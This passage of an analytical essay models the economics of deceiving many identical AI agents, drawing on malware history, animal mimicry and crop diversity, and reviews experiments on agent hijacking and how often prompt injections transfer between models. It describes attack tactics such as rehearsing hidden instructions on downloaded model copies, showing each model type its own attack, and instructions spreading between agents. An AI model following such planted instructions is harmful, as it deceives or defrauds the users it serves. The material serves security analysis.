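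If the copies are divided equally among K types of AI model, and an attack on one type never works on another, each attack earns $50,000/K. With two types, an attack earns $25,000, which is still more than it costs. With three, it earns $16,667, which is less than it costs, so the attacker leaves all three types alone.

With two types instead of one, the attacker develops two attacks for $40,000 and still fools 10,000 copies, but profit falls from $30,000 to $10,000. A third type makes attacking unprofitable, so no copies are fooled. Someone who counted only victims would conclude that the move from one type to two had failed, even though it removed two-thirds of the profit.

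The protection from having several types weakens as deployment grows. Three types deter this attacker up to 1.2 million copies, but ten million copies would need 26. If the number of popular AI models stays roughly constant while agents multiply, each type eventually becomes worth attacking by itself. Cheaper attacks also weaken the protection. If the development cost drops to $2,000, one million copies need 26 types.

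An equal split between types is also the best case for the defenders. If one AI model runs 80% of the million agents and two others run 10% each, an attack on the popular one earns $40,000. An attack on either of the others earns only $5,000, so those two are safe, but they run only 20% of the agents.

### Attacks that transfer

An attack made for one AI model may also work on another. Let t be the transfer rate, meaning the success rate on the other types divided by the success rate on the type the attacker had in mind. One attack then earns

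(N/K)(1 + (K − 1)t)ag

The first part is the income from the intended type, and the part with t is the income from the other K − 1 types. With the same figures as before, one attack earns the following amounts.

| Equal types (K) | No transfer | t = 0.1 | t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | $25,000 | $27,500 | $37,500 |
| 3 | $16,667 | $20,000 | $33,333 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $14,000 | $30,000 |
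| 10 | $5,000 | $9,500 | $27,500 |
| 100 | $500 | $5,450 | $25,250 |

At a transfer rate of 0.1, deterring the attacker takes four types instead of three. At 0.5, no number of types is enough, because the attack always earns at least $25,000. The attacker's income never falls below tNag, however many types there are, so splitting the population can deter an attacker only if t is below C/(Nag). That limit is 0.4 for a million copies and 0.04 for ten million. Once enough agents are in use, even modest transfer can make diversity ineffective, so the case for diversity depends heavily on the transfer rates measured in experiments.

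Diversity can reduce harm even when it doesn't deter an attack. With two types and t = 0.5, one attack fools 7,500 copies instead of 10,000. A second attack designed for the other type would add only $12,500, so it isn't worth developing. The attacker makes $17,500, more than the $10,000 available from two types with no transfer, but fools fewer agents.

The formula uses one value of t for every pair of AI models. In practice, attacks probably transfer often between models from the same developer and less often between models from different developers. Ten models from two developers may therefore protect users little better than two models would.

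### The Mac malware prediction

The history of Mac malware gives some idea of how well such calculations predict attacks. For years, criminals wrote malware for Windows and mostly ignored Macs. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to estimate when that would change.

His attacker chooses between the two kinds of computer. Let f be the Windows share of computers, and suppose every machine is worth the same once infected. All Windows users run antivirus software, which stops a share p of new attacks, and no Mac users do. An attack on Windows then reaches (1 − p)f of all computers and an attack on Macs reaches 1 − f. The attacker is indifferent when

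(1 − p)f = 1 − f

With p = 0.8, f is 5/6, so Macs become the better target once their share passes about 16.7%.

This equation does not include the total number of computers. O'Donnell's model assumes that the attacker will pick one of two targets, whereas the fixed-cost calculation tests whether either is worth attacking. A tenfold increase in all computers would leave his threshold unchanged but make both targets more likely to be profitable to attack.

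In spring 2012, when Apple's share was about 11%, a program called Flashback infected about 700,000 Macs. The original model had predicted an outbreak only at a higher share, and O'Donnell blamed the detection rate for the error. In a Forbes article that MacSurfer carries, Andy Greenberg recalculated the threshold using a detection rate of 93%, the worst result in a recent antivirus test, and got 6.5%. Macs had passed that share years before Flashback, so the corrected model predicts an outbreak too early. With the test's best result, 99.7%, the threshold falls to 0.3%. The model is of little use for predicting when an outbreak will happen, because its threshold depends so heavily on a detection rate that is hard to measure.

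How far O'Donnell's prediction missed also depends on which market-share figures are used. Engadget (2011) reported that Macs had a share of 11.7% to 17.6% in the US, Canada and several European countries, based on visits to popular websites in February 2011, so O'Donnell was nearly right in some places. *OS X Mass Exploitation*, published on Securelist by the security company Kaspersky, puts Apple's share at just over 5% of computers worldwide in 2011.

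O'Donnell acknowledged that he had left out the cost of switching targets. A security researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* thought that breaking into either system took about the same effort, but that Windows attackers could buy ready-made tools while Mac attackers had to build their own. That would delay attacks on Macs. But Flashback's makers avoided some of this work by using publicly known flaws that Apple had been slow to fix.

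O'Donnell's model also omits competition between attackers, which has the opposite effect. It assumes that a single attacker gets all the income from Windows. If ten equally capable gangs share that income, one of them does better by switching to Macs once the Mac share passes about 2%. Gangs would then switch a few at a time. Kaspersky's count of Mac malware fits this better than a sudden switch, since it rose steadily from almost none in 2003 to around 250 in April 2012. O'Donnell said in Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* that attackers were "testing the waters".

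Flashback supports the general idea that attackers respond to payoffs, but it doesn't show why the prediction was wrong. Detection, measurement, switching costs, rivals and slow repairs could each explain much of the error, and we can't separate them with only one outbreak of that size.

The economic model still implies that a rare AI model is safe only while the popular one is nearly as easy to attack. If the popular one's developer blocks 99% of attacks and the rare one's blocks none, attackers prefer the rare one as soon as it runs about 1% of agents. A user who chooses an unusual AI model to hide from attackers may therefore become a more attractive target.

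O'Donnell took market shares as given. Arce (2016), in *Malware and Market Share*, let users choose their platform too, and found that better security attracts users, who in turn attract attackers. In his equilibrium, the ratio of two platforms' market shares is the square root of the inverse ratio of their vulnerabilities, so to have three times as many users as its rival, a platform must be one-ninth as vulnerable. Developers of a leading AI model might well face the same problem, with each security improvement attracting more users and so making the model a more valuable target.

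The exact formula is hard to believe, though. Arce reports that Windows had 91% of the PC market and Macs 7.5%, so his formula would make Windows about 150 times less vulnerable than Macs. The square root comes from his assumption that attacks spread between users of the same platform, which makes a large platform doubly attractive. A misleading product page does not spread from one shopping agent to another, so we have even less reason to expect the square root to apply to such agents.

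### When victims are hard to find

Both models assume that an attacker knows what will work. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, considered attackers who don't. In his model, some targets yield a gain when attacked and the rest yield nothing, and each attempt costs the attacker something either way. Attacking everyone pays only if

share of viable targets > cost / (cost + gain)

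where a viable target is one that yields a gain. If 1% of people are viable, a success must be worth 99 times what an attempt costs. The expression has the same form as the earlier trust threshold, but here it is the attacker who has to worry about false positives.

An attacker who can't profit from attacking everyone has to choose targets. In Herley's model, the attacker scores each target on visible clues, and viable targets tend to score higher. In one example, a randomly chosen viable target outscores a nonviable one 90% of the time, and a success is worth nine times the cost of an attempt. If 10% of the population is viable, the most profitable strategy attacks about 82% of the viable targets, so 8.2% of the population become victims. If only 1% is viable, the best strategy attacks just 34% of them, so 0.34% of the population become victims. A tenfold drop in victim density, the viable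 share of the population, therefore reduces the number of victims 24-fold.

The number of victims falls faster than the density of viable targets because there are fewer viable targets to find and mistaken attacks consume more of the profit, so the attacker pursues only the targets most likely to be viable. The drop is steeper at lower densities. When a success is worth 100 times the cost of an attack, a fall from one viable target in 100,000 to one in a million cuts the number of victims about a thousandfold.

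Herley uses this to explain why scammers mention Nigeria. An email costs almost nothing to send, but each reply leads to hours of correspondence. Sending a story that most people laugh at helps the scammer avoid wasting those hours on people who would back out later.

Herley also considers splitting victims into groups that each need a different attack. If an attacker would successfully attack 34% of viable targets when a single attack works on all of them, dividing the same targets into 20 such groups cuts that share 17-fold, to about 2%. Every split saves some people in his model because the attacker pays for each attempt, whereas splitting the population in two saved nobody in the fixed-cost calculation.

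Whether this helps AI agents depends on that cost per attempt. Herley notes that it is close to zero for spam, so a spammer has no reason for restraint. A misleading page is similar, since one more visit by an agent costs the seller almost nothing. His result should protect agents better against attacks that need work for each target, such as an email written for one company's assistant, or a theft that requires moving the money through other people's accounts.

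### Rehearsing on an identical copy

Herley calls a further difficulty in finding rare victims a Catch-22. An attacker must pick targets accurately to make a profit, but may need hundreds of past victims to learn how. When victims are rare, the attacker runs out of money before learning enough. In one of his examples, each attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds, so an attacker with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of spending it all before finding a victim.

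Identical copies ease this problem. A scammer can't tell how gullible a person is without attempting the scam. An agent's weaknesses, however, come largely from its AI model, and an attacker can usually get access to the same model by paying for an account or downloading the weights. The attacker can then test texts in private, where each failure costs a few cents and warns no victim. A text that works on one copy is evidence about every other copy, so the attacker doesn't need hundreds of past victims to learn from. The attacker then publishes only the text that worked.

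A search that succeeds once in 1,000 tries costs $50 on average at five cents a test and $20,000 at $20 an attempt. Rehearsal therefore reduces the development cost C and raises the acceptance rate a, and the attacker can spread the saving over every copy in use. Rehearsal costs the same however many copies there are, but its result becomes more valuable as the number grows.

Uniform weights are not quite enough to ensure that an attack rehearsed on one copy works on another, because the company that runs an agent may add instructions and filters that the attacker can't see. A text that succeeds nine times out of ten in rehearsal might succeed once in a hundred against the company's product. If anyone can sign up for the product, the attacker can rehearse on it directly, but the company may notice a customer who keeps testing strange texts.

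An attacker also can't fully determine by rehearsal whether a target is viable. Herley points out that a theft requires many things to go right. For example, the victim must have money, and the thief must be able to move it irreversibly. An attacker can use an identical copy to test whether the agent will follow a hidden order, but not whether a particular customer's bank will block the payment.

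Other features of the web make it easier to sort targets. Franklin and colleagues describe websites that detect a visiting agent and show it a different page from the one people see. They warn that requiring agents to identify themselves could help attackers tailor content to those agents. If several types of AI model were in use, an attacker could use such a site to show each type its own attack. The attacker would still have to pay to develop each attack, but would not waste visits by showing an agent an attack designed for another type.

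Herley suggests that defenders add to the attacker's false positives by planting decoys that look like good targets but yield nothing. In his model, reducing the share of good targets from one in 100 to one in 1,000 cuts the number of victims 45-fold, so a moderate number of decoys could have a large effect. A developer with identical copies could easily produce convincing decoys, because a decoy that runs the same AI model behaves just like a customer's agent. As with the rest of Herley's argument, decoys hurt only attackers who spend money or effort on each target.

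### Rivals and the lifetime of an attack

A profitable target attracts more than one attacker. If the million copies can each be fooled only once, perhaps because each customer buys one pair of headphones, rivals must share the $50,000. Two attackers would earn $25,000 each, but a third would reduce each share to $16,667, below the $20,000 that each spends on development. With ten million copies, 25 attackers could cover their development costs. Most of the extra income from deployment therefore goes into development, and each attacker makes little profit.

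Competition can lower each attacker's profit without protecting customers. If two attackers split the same victims, 10,000 customers per million still lose money, and the agents face more attempts. If different sellers can deceive the same agent on different days, they don't have to split victims, and the total number of victims grows. Competition reduces harm when attacks interfere with one another, as in the earlier experiment where competing pages all lost recommendations.

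Rival criminals may also help one another by selling tools, even if they keep their results secret. Herley thinks they mostly do, since competition in crime only reduces returns, so each must learn alone which targets are profitable. Scientific American reports Windows malware prices of hundreds or thousands of dollars. If someone sold a ready-made attack on an AI model for $1,000, a buyer would break even at 20,000 copies instead of 400,000.

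An attack's profit depends as much on how long it keeps working as on how many copies it can reach. Suppose the million agents meet the page at a steady rate over ten weeks. The attack then earns $5,000 a week and takes four weeks to recover its $20,000 cost. If the developer stops it after three weeks, the attacker loses money. With ten million copies, the attack earns $50,000 a week and recovers its cost in less than three days. The time a developer has to make an attack unprofitable is inversely proportional to the number of copies.

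Flashback shows how repairs determine that time. Oracle, which maintains Java, fixed one of the flaws on February 15, 2012. Attacks on it began by March 10, but Apple did not fix its own version of Java until April 3. By Securelist's dates, another flaw stayed open on Macs for four months after attackers began using it. An Apple update also removed Flashback from infected machines, as ;login: noted, so one company could end the attack on every Mac that installed the update.

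The weak point of central repair in the Windows era was that users had to install the patches themselves. The Slammer worm spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier, because many users hadn't installed the patch. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers doesn't face this delay, but copies that users have downloaded are more like old Windows machines. One victim's complaint can protect everyone if the developer has a fix that works and can apply it to all the copies.

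More copies also mean more victims to complain. If a developer could stop an attack the moment it had 3,000 victims, the attacker would take in $15,000 and lose money however many agents were in use. Delay weakens this protection. If the fix takes another week, the attack reaches 4,000 victims among a million copies and breaks even, but among ten million copies it reaches 13,000 and takes in $65,000. If the attack is a sales claim that nobody recognizes as deceptive, nobody complains, and the attack has no natural end.

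An attacker can also revise an attack that has stopped working, though the revision may make it less effective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a trading experiment in which a manipulative tactic could be adapted to evade better and better detectors, but lost effectiveness as it changed. Similarly, odd spellings can get spam past a filter but put off readers. Revising an attack is still probably cheaper than starting again. If a new version costs $2,000, it needs 400 successes to recover its cost, which takes less than three days at a thousand successes a week.

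## Field and laboratory evidence from animals, crops and microbes

In the signalling models, deceivers do worse as they become common, and in the economic models they do worse when their targets differ from one another. Both predictions rest on assumptions about how the targets react. Biologists have tested the first prediction mainly on butterflies, fish and birds, and the second on crops, animals and bacteria.

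### Mimics and their originals

On the Ryukyu Islands of southern Japan, some females of the swallowtail butterfly *Papilio polytes* look like the males, while others mimic *Pachliopta aristolochiae*, a species that birds find unpalatable. Negative frequency dependence would explain why some females lack this protection against birds, if mimics multiply only until they survive no better than non-mimetic females.

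If that is right, islands with more of the unpalatable species should support more mimics. Tsurui-Sato, Sato and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence for frequency-dependent selection maintaining polymorphism in the Batesian mimic Papilio polytes*, tested this by netting butterflies on eight islands between 2014 and 2017. They kept every butterfly they recorded, so they couldn't count any of them twice, and they caught enough for a comparison on five islands. For each of these they calculated two shares:

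mimic ratio = mimetic females / all *P. polytes* females

advantage index = originals / (originals + mimetic females)

The advantage index is the share of butterflies with the warning pattern that are unpalatable. A catch of 60 originals, 20 mimetic females and 20 plain females would give a mimic ratio of 50% and an advantage index of 75%.

Islands with a higher advantage index also had a higher mimic ratio. Neighboring islands might have similar butterflies just because the populations are related, so Tsurui-Sato and colleagues compared the islands in pairs and controlled in turn for geographic distance, genetic distance and climate. The correlation between differences in the two measures stayed between 0.90 and 0.92. With an older version of the index, which also counts plain females, the correlation was 0.70 to 0.77.

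The genetic part of that study used only mitochondrial DNA, which butterflies inherit from their mothers. *Population genetic structure and evolution of Batesian mimicry in Papilio polytes* (Sato, Tsurui-Sato and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis with hundreds of nuclear DNA markers from 93 butterflies, and the correlation remained. Shared ancestry is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the follow-up used the same counts of mimics and originals, so it isn't an independent test of the main result.

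The study covers only five islands, and nobody tested the relation by moving butterflies between them, but two older observations support it. A 1982 survey of seven islands found the same relation, and the mimic ratio on Miyako Island rose rapidly between 1975 and 1989, after the unpalatable species settled there. Chance in sampling would tend to produce a negative relation between the mimic ratio and the advantage index, because each extra mimetic female caught raises the ratio and lowers the index. The study found a positive relation, which strengthens the evidence.

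The result still doesn't quite match the simplest theory, because the advantage index was higher on islands where mimics made up more of the females. In the earlier entry calculation, deceivers multiply until false signals reach the trust threshold, which is the same share everywhere, so islands with more originals should have more mimics but the same index. Perhaps the islands haven't reached equilibrium, or the disguise has some other disadvantage that grows as more females have it. Mimics seem to be more common where their originals are more common, but birds' distrust probably isn't the only thing that sets their number.

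The Ryukyu surveys also counted mimics without measuring how well their disguise protected them. Biologists can judge this from beak marks on the wings of butterflies that escaped. Aluthwattha, Harrison and colleagues looked for these marks on about 200 butterflies at each of 11 sites in Sri Lanka and southwest China (*Does spatial variation in predation pressure modulate selection for aposematism?*, 2017). Birds attacked mimics more often than the toxic species they imitated, so the disguise gave less protection than real toxicity. This doesn't show whether protection declines as mimics multiply, and Aluthwattha and colleagues note that field data on how mimics and the species they imitate fare are limited.

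### More victims, better hunting

The bluestriped fangblenny, a small reef fish, is an aggressive mimic, which makes it closer to a seller with a misleading page. It has the colors of a young bluestreak cleaner wrasse, which eats parasites off other fish, but the blenny tears off their flesh and scales. Cheney and Côté (2005), in *Frequency-dependent success of aggressive mimics in a cleaning symbiosis*, found that its attacks succeeded more often where blennies were rarer relative to cleaners. This matches the models' prediction that the success rate per attempt falls as deceivers become more common.

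Cheney and Côté also found that attacks succeeded more often on reefs with more potential victims. They suggest that each victim in a crowd meets a mimic too rarely to learn to avoid it. This second finding is more directly relevant to deploying more AI agents because it concerns the number of receivers rather than the frequency of false signals.

A large number of potential victims could protect the mimics. Suppose each fish avoids blennies for good after three bites. On a reef with 100 potential victims, the blennies can take at most 300 bites before every fish is wary. With 1,000 victims they can take 3,000, and the first few hundred bites barely change how the average fish behaves. *Who Resembles Whom?*, a study of lookalikes among reef fish, describes slow learning in real fish that meet another blenny imitating the same cleaner. Experienced fish learn to tell this blenny from the cleaner,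 but a fish will sometimes invite the same blenny to clean it several times in quick succession, and be bitten each time, before it starts to keep away.

Dilution is only a suggested explanation for a pattern across reefs, and there is some doubt about whether the fangblenny's colors lure victims. *Interactions between fangblennies (Plagiotremus rhinorhynchus) and their potential victims* (Johnson and Hull, 2006) reports that 7.4% of attacks on fish posing for a cleaner succeeded, compared with 71.6% of surprise attacks. Johnson and Hull think the disguise mainly lets blennies hunt near adult cleaner wrasses, where other fish gather. In that case, the blenny fools the cleaner rather than its victims. Attacks might then succeed more often where cleaners are plentiful because the hunting is better there, without distrust playing any part.

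A deceiver can do worse as it becomes common even when it isn't copying an honest original. Some female damselflies look like males, which may spare them unnecessary matings. Falk and colleagues describe two explanations. If males mistake these females for other males, the disguise works best when real males far outnumber the lookalikes. But males may instead learn to look for whichever kind of female is most common. Any rare kind then escapes notice, whatever it resembles, and the ratio of real males to lookalikes doesn't matter. Falk and colleagues add that researchers who propose female mimicry often leave key parts of it untested, including how often the parties meet.

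The second explanation partly addresses the earlier concern that the biological results might not apply to tricks that exploit a quirk of an AI model without imitating anything. Such a trick could still become less effective as it becomes more common, if developers learn to look for the tricks they see most often.

### Changing the signal

The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, steals food by giving false alarms. Drongos follow other animals, including meerkats and birds called pied babblers, and call an alarm when they see a predator, which sends the others running for cover. When one of these animals finds a large piece of food, a drongo may call the alarm with no predator in sight and take the food the animal leaves behind. Drongos get 23% of their food, by weight, through theft. The victims have good reason to keep listening, since the true alarms let them spend less time on the lookout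 and more time feeding.

In *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014) studied 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari Desert. Each drongo has between 9 and 32 types of alarm call, averaging 17. Drongos use 51 types in false alarms, of which six are their own and 45 imitate the alarms of other species.

To find out why drongos vary their alarm calls, Flower and colleagues gave a babbler some food, played it three alarm calls 20 minutes apart and timed how long it took to resume eating after each. They tested 22 babblers with four sequences each, three days apart, and recorded 264 responses. Two sequences repeated one call three times, either a drongo's own alarm or its imitation of a starling's. The other two switched from one of these calls to the other for the third playing. Babblers resumed eating sooner after the third call than after the first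 if the call stayed the same, but took about as long if it changed.

In a separate test, 20 babblers stayed away from their food longer after an imitated alarm than after the drongo's own alarm. But an imitation of the babblers' alarm worked no better than an imitation of the starling's, so matching the call to the victim gave the drongos no measurable benefit.

In 151 repeated attempts to steal from the same kind of victim, 42 wild drongos changed their call 74% of the time, and they did so more often after a failure. After a failure, the next theft was more likely to succeed if the drongo changed its call. However, Flower and colleagues based this second result on only 60 attempts, which they observed without experimental control, and it is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

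The playbacks stopped after three calls, so they don't show how long varying the calls keeps working. Flower and colleagues accept that victims may eventually learn to ignore a drongo's whole repertoire. If each call fooled a particular babbler twice before it stopped working, and the babbler never forgot, a drongo with 17 calls could steal from it 34 times instead of twice, but no more. A babbler that forgets quickly enough might never learn to ignore all the calls.

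A victim can also respond according to who is calling, regardless of which call it hears. Siberian jays live in groups, and neighbors sometimes intrude and give false warnings to get at food. In *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) played recorded warnings to breeding jays. The jays fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their group than when it was a neighbor or a stranger. A stranger would gain little by learning a new call to use on such a listener.

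Tufted capuchin monkeys seem to judge alarm calls by the situation. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* (Wheeler and Hammerschmidt, 2012) describes how they use false alarms to distract one another from food, with limited success because listeners often ignore alarms in such situations. A monkey can do this without hearing anything wrong with the call. In effect, it applies the trust threshold separately to alarms near food, where many are false, and to alarms elsewhere, where most are true. It keeps most of the benefit of honest alarms but risks ignoring a real predator while feeding.

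### Do varied hosts suffer less?

A parasite has the same problem as an attacker facing several AI models, although it doesn't usually deceive in the sense used here. It must get past its host's defenses, and what works on one host may fail on another with different genes. Farmers have long suspected that fields of a single variety are more prone to disease. Zhu and colleagues reported in 2000 that planting a mixture of rice varieties controlled rice blast, a fungal disease, well enough to make fungicides unnecessary, and doubled the yield of one desirable variety.

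That result is unusually good. *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020) mentions that mixtures of crop varieties yield only about 2% to 4% more than single varieties on average. The paper's own analysis combined 102 studies that compared parasitism in more and less diverse populations of the same species. "Parasitism" here covers how many hosts are infected, how heavy the infections are and how many hosts die.

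| Type of study | Number of studies | Parasitism in more diverse populations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on crops | 55 | 42% lower | 31% to 54% lower |
| Experiments on other hosts | 24 | 18% lower | 1% to 32% lower |
| Surveys of natural populations | 22 | No consistent relation | Correlation of −0.21 to 0.15 |

The crop figure averages over studies. Averaging over the 235 separate experiments within them gives a reduction of 51%.

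Mixtures worked better in crops partly because researchers usually knew which varieties resisted the disease. They knew this in 54 of the 55 crop studies, whereas in 22 of 25 experiments on other hosts they made the mixtures without knowing. Uneven mixtures also cut disease more than even ones, and over half of the uneven ones contained a larger share of resistant plants. Some of the benefit in crops therefore comes from adding resistant plants, which would have helped even without diversity. Gibson and Nguyen call the crop results a best case.

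Some surveys of natural populations found much less parasitism in diverse populations, and others found much more. Gibson and Nguyen think one mechanism could produce both results. If parasites do best on the most common type of host, they reduce its numbers and give rare types an advantage. Heavy parasitism can then cause diversity, so the two appear together. Where something else sets the level of diversity, as when a few founders settle an island, the protective effect should be easier to see. The surveys fit this to some extent, with a correlation of −0.46 between diversity and parasitism across island populations and no clear relation on mainlands. Threatened species also showed a negative correlation, but the data included only three.

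Host diversity protects mainly against specialist parasites, which infect a single species. *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity-Uncertainty Model* (Paplauskas, 2026) reanalyzed 211 comparisons from studies of animals and bacteria. Diversity significantly reduced the success of specialists. For parasites that infect several species, the estimated reductions were smaller and could be due to chance. An attack that transfers between AI models is like a parasite that infects several species.

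Paplauskas also looked at how much outcomes vary between populations. When a single strain of parasite meets uniform hosts, nearly all of them are susceptible or nearly all are resistant, as in the earlier example of a misleading sentence that fools every copy of an AI model or none. Outcomes should therefore vary a lot from one population to the next, and mixing the hosts should reduce that variation. For specialist parasites with little diversity of their own, outcomes did vary less when hosts were mixed, but the effect isn't significant by itself (p = 0.08). Almost all of those comparisons come from laboratories, while most comparisons with diverse parasites come from the field, so it is hard to separate the effect of parasite diversity from that of the setting.

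Both analyses discuss Ganz and Ebert's water flea experiment, which better fits the earlier arithmetic for a single untested attack. In that experiment, host diversity reduced infection only when the parasites were diverse too. If many different attacks circulate, a uniform population is likely to meet one that works on all its members. In Paplauskas's pooled results, however, host diversity also helped against specialist parasites with little diversity.

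Bacteria show how variety can stop a parasite from adapting. Many carry an immune system called CRISPR, which stores short pieces of DNA from viruses and uses them to recognize those viruses later. A virus can escape by mutating the piece that a bacterium recognizes. One bacterium may hold only a few useful pieces, but if its neighbors hold different ones, a virus that escapes it still fails against the rest. *Ecological drivers of CRISPR immune systems* describes this variety across a population as an effective barrier to viral escape. Van Houte and colleagues tested the benefit experimentally in 2016, in one of the studies that Gibson and Nguyen collected.

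This protection relies on the virus having to escape many defenses in turn. With 50 equally common types of bacteria, a virus that has mutated to escape one of them can infect 2% of the population. If each infected cell releases enough viruses to reach 20 other cells, on average only 0.4 of those 20 will be susceptible, and the mutant dies out before it can acquire a second mutation. In a uniform population the same mutant could infect all 20. (These numbers are invented.)

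### What carries over to AI agents

Deception becomes less effective as it becomes more common only if receivers suffer the consequences. A fish that loses scales to a blenny has a reason to avoid the next one, and a babbler that hides after a false alarm loses its meal. Between updates, copies of an AI model are more like the receivers that never adapt in the signalling model, unless they remember bad purchases.

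In nature, deceivers and the animals they deceive both evolve slowly. Birds can learn within a lifetime, but each new generation starts with little or no experience, and the mimics on Miyako took years to respond to the arrival of the species they mimic. On the web, a seller can rewrite a page in minutes, while the copies that read it stay the same until they are updated. An update can correct every copy at once, but it can also introduce a new weakness into all of them. Babblers that have heard different calls, by contrast, will differ in which calls still fool them.

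More copies therefore help a deceiver when receivers learn separately, but not when a developer learns on behalf of every copy. Suppose again that three deceptions are enough to teach a receiver. A thousand fish that learn separately can suffer 3,000 bites. A million customers who learn separately can make three million bad purchases, and if each of them meets the trick only once, none learns to avoid it. Cheney and Côté suspected this kind of dilution on crowded reefs. If a developer could learn from the first three complaints and immediately correct every copy, the total would be three deceptions, however many copies were in use.

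Most developers probably fall somewhere between the two, and closer to the reef when customers don't notice the deception.

An AI copy with no memory of earlier pages cannot learn to ignore a repeated trick, so a deceiver has no need to vary it, as a drongo does, until a developer starts to block particular texts. A drongo has at most 32 calls to choose from, but a seller can use an AI model to write new versions without such a limit. The jays' defense therefore looks more promising, because a marketplace that keeps a record of each seller can ignore how a claim is worded. But a dishonest seller may be able to open a new account, whereas a strange jay cannot easily take on the voice of a former group member. Flower and colleagues similarly expect evolution to favor deceivers that can disguise who they are.

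The crop studies suggest choosing AI models for known differences in their weaknesses. Two models from different companies may still fail in the same way, just as crop varieties mixed without checking their resistance sometimes succumb to the same disease. Farmers can look up which varieties resist which disease, but few people who deploy agents have comparable information about models.

Even a well-chosen mixture should protect agents less than it protects rice, because a fungus has to spread from plant to plant. Suppose each infected plant in a uniform field infects four others. If the farmer mixes five varieties in equal shares, and the fungus can infect only one of them, each infected plant infects 0.8 others on average. Ten initial infections then lead to about 50 in total, instead of an epidemic across most of the field. Agents visit a deceptive page directly, so it doesn't need one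 victim to reach the next. If it fools only one of five equally common AI models, it still fools a fifth of the agents that read it, so the mixture reduces the number of fooled agents by at most 80%.

Agents that pass on what they read are an exception. If an agent copies a hidden instruction into its messages to other agents, the instruction can spread much as a fungus does. A mixture of AI models could then stop an outbreak early. The same would be true of false claims that agents repeat in reviews or summaries for other agents to read.

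## Experiments on whether one deception works on many AI agents

Whether a deceiver can use one text against many agents depends on how often a text that fools one copy of an AI model also fools other copies, and how often it fools different models. The economic calculations used assumed values for both rates. Researchers have measured them, though mostly with hidden instructions rather than sales claims.

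### Copies of the same AI model

The shared branch name was one of several coincidences in Anthropic's multi-agent research. Several agents in separate runs gave their first short story the same title, though nobody had suggested a subject. When each agent in a group had to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if they all do it, the agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at once. Anthropic concludes that when one agent makes a bad decision, many agents in the same situation will probably make it too. These are examples, not a systematic measurement, and nobody was trying to deceive the agents.

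A copy can still resist a text that fools another copy. If an AI model is about equally likely to follow or ignore a hidden instruction, the randomness in its choice of words may determine whether a given copy obeys. The company using a copy may have told it to ignore instructions in emails. A copy without a payment tool can't send anyone money. A copy that keeps notes may also have a record of a seller's previous trick.

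Repeating an attack gives some idea of how much its success depends on chance. *Decision Hijacking* (2026) describes a test of Jev, a system that chooses among listed actions and reports a probability for each. The test covered 510 attacks, each sent five times in each of three separate runs. For 506 of them, Jev chose the attacker's action equally often in every run. Attacks that never work would also produce this agreement, but the probabilities Jev gave to the attacker's action also had correlations above 0.99 between runs.

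Chance mattered more in a test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that attacks aimed at making the agent carry out five harmful tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, almost no attack would have failed all 25 times. About a fifth of the attacks therefore seem to fail however often they are repeated, while the rest work on roughly 71% of attempts (57/80). Twenty-five attempts on one agent are much like 25 copies reading the same page, so a page would typically fool either none of the copies or a good share of them.

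Copies that read the same page are usually working on different requests, but CAISI's results suggest that this protects them only weakly. Its staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks while the agent worked on one set of user requests, then tested them on requests they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. The new attacks also worked when the agent had different tools and was booking travel or handling bank payments instead of office work.

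The same deception may succeed or fail more randomly on very small AI models. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports that repeated attempts on a model with 1.5 billion weights were close to independent, and estimates that someone who resends one prompt ten times succeeds at least once in 93.6% of cases. One copy's resistance is therefore a poor guide to whether the next copy of such a model will resist.

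An attacker can also select texts that work reliably. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how people respond to compromised agents, required attacks that would give every participant the same experience. It tested nine attack scenarios ten times each on six AI models, and the attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model. On GPT-4o, the model chosen for the study, they succeeded in 89 of 90 trials (98.9%).

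The software around an AI model can affect whether an attack works more than chance does. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested four agent programs running on the same AI model, trying each of 16 attacks up to three times per program. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, the most popular program, while 11 worked on NemoClaw and seven each on IronClaw and Nanobot. Some programs blocked attacks by isolating tools from the rest of the computer, and others lacked the feature that an attack needed. Two attacks worked on all four programs, including one that sent messages without permission.

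These attacks mostly exploited flaws in the programs, and the AI model usually cooperated. The experiment therefore shows that copies differ in how much damage they can do once deceived, but it provides less evidence about how easily they are deceived.

### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run the largest tests of attacks on different AI models. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes against 22 AI models in 44 scenarios. Every model broke its rules at least once in every scenario.

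Entrants could chat with an agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read. Planted instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct chat. The organizers then tried successful attacks on other AI models. Attacks that had worked on the more resistant models were the most likely to work on others, and models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the competition, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks worked on other AI models.

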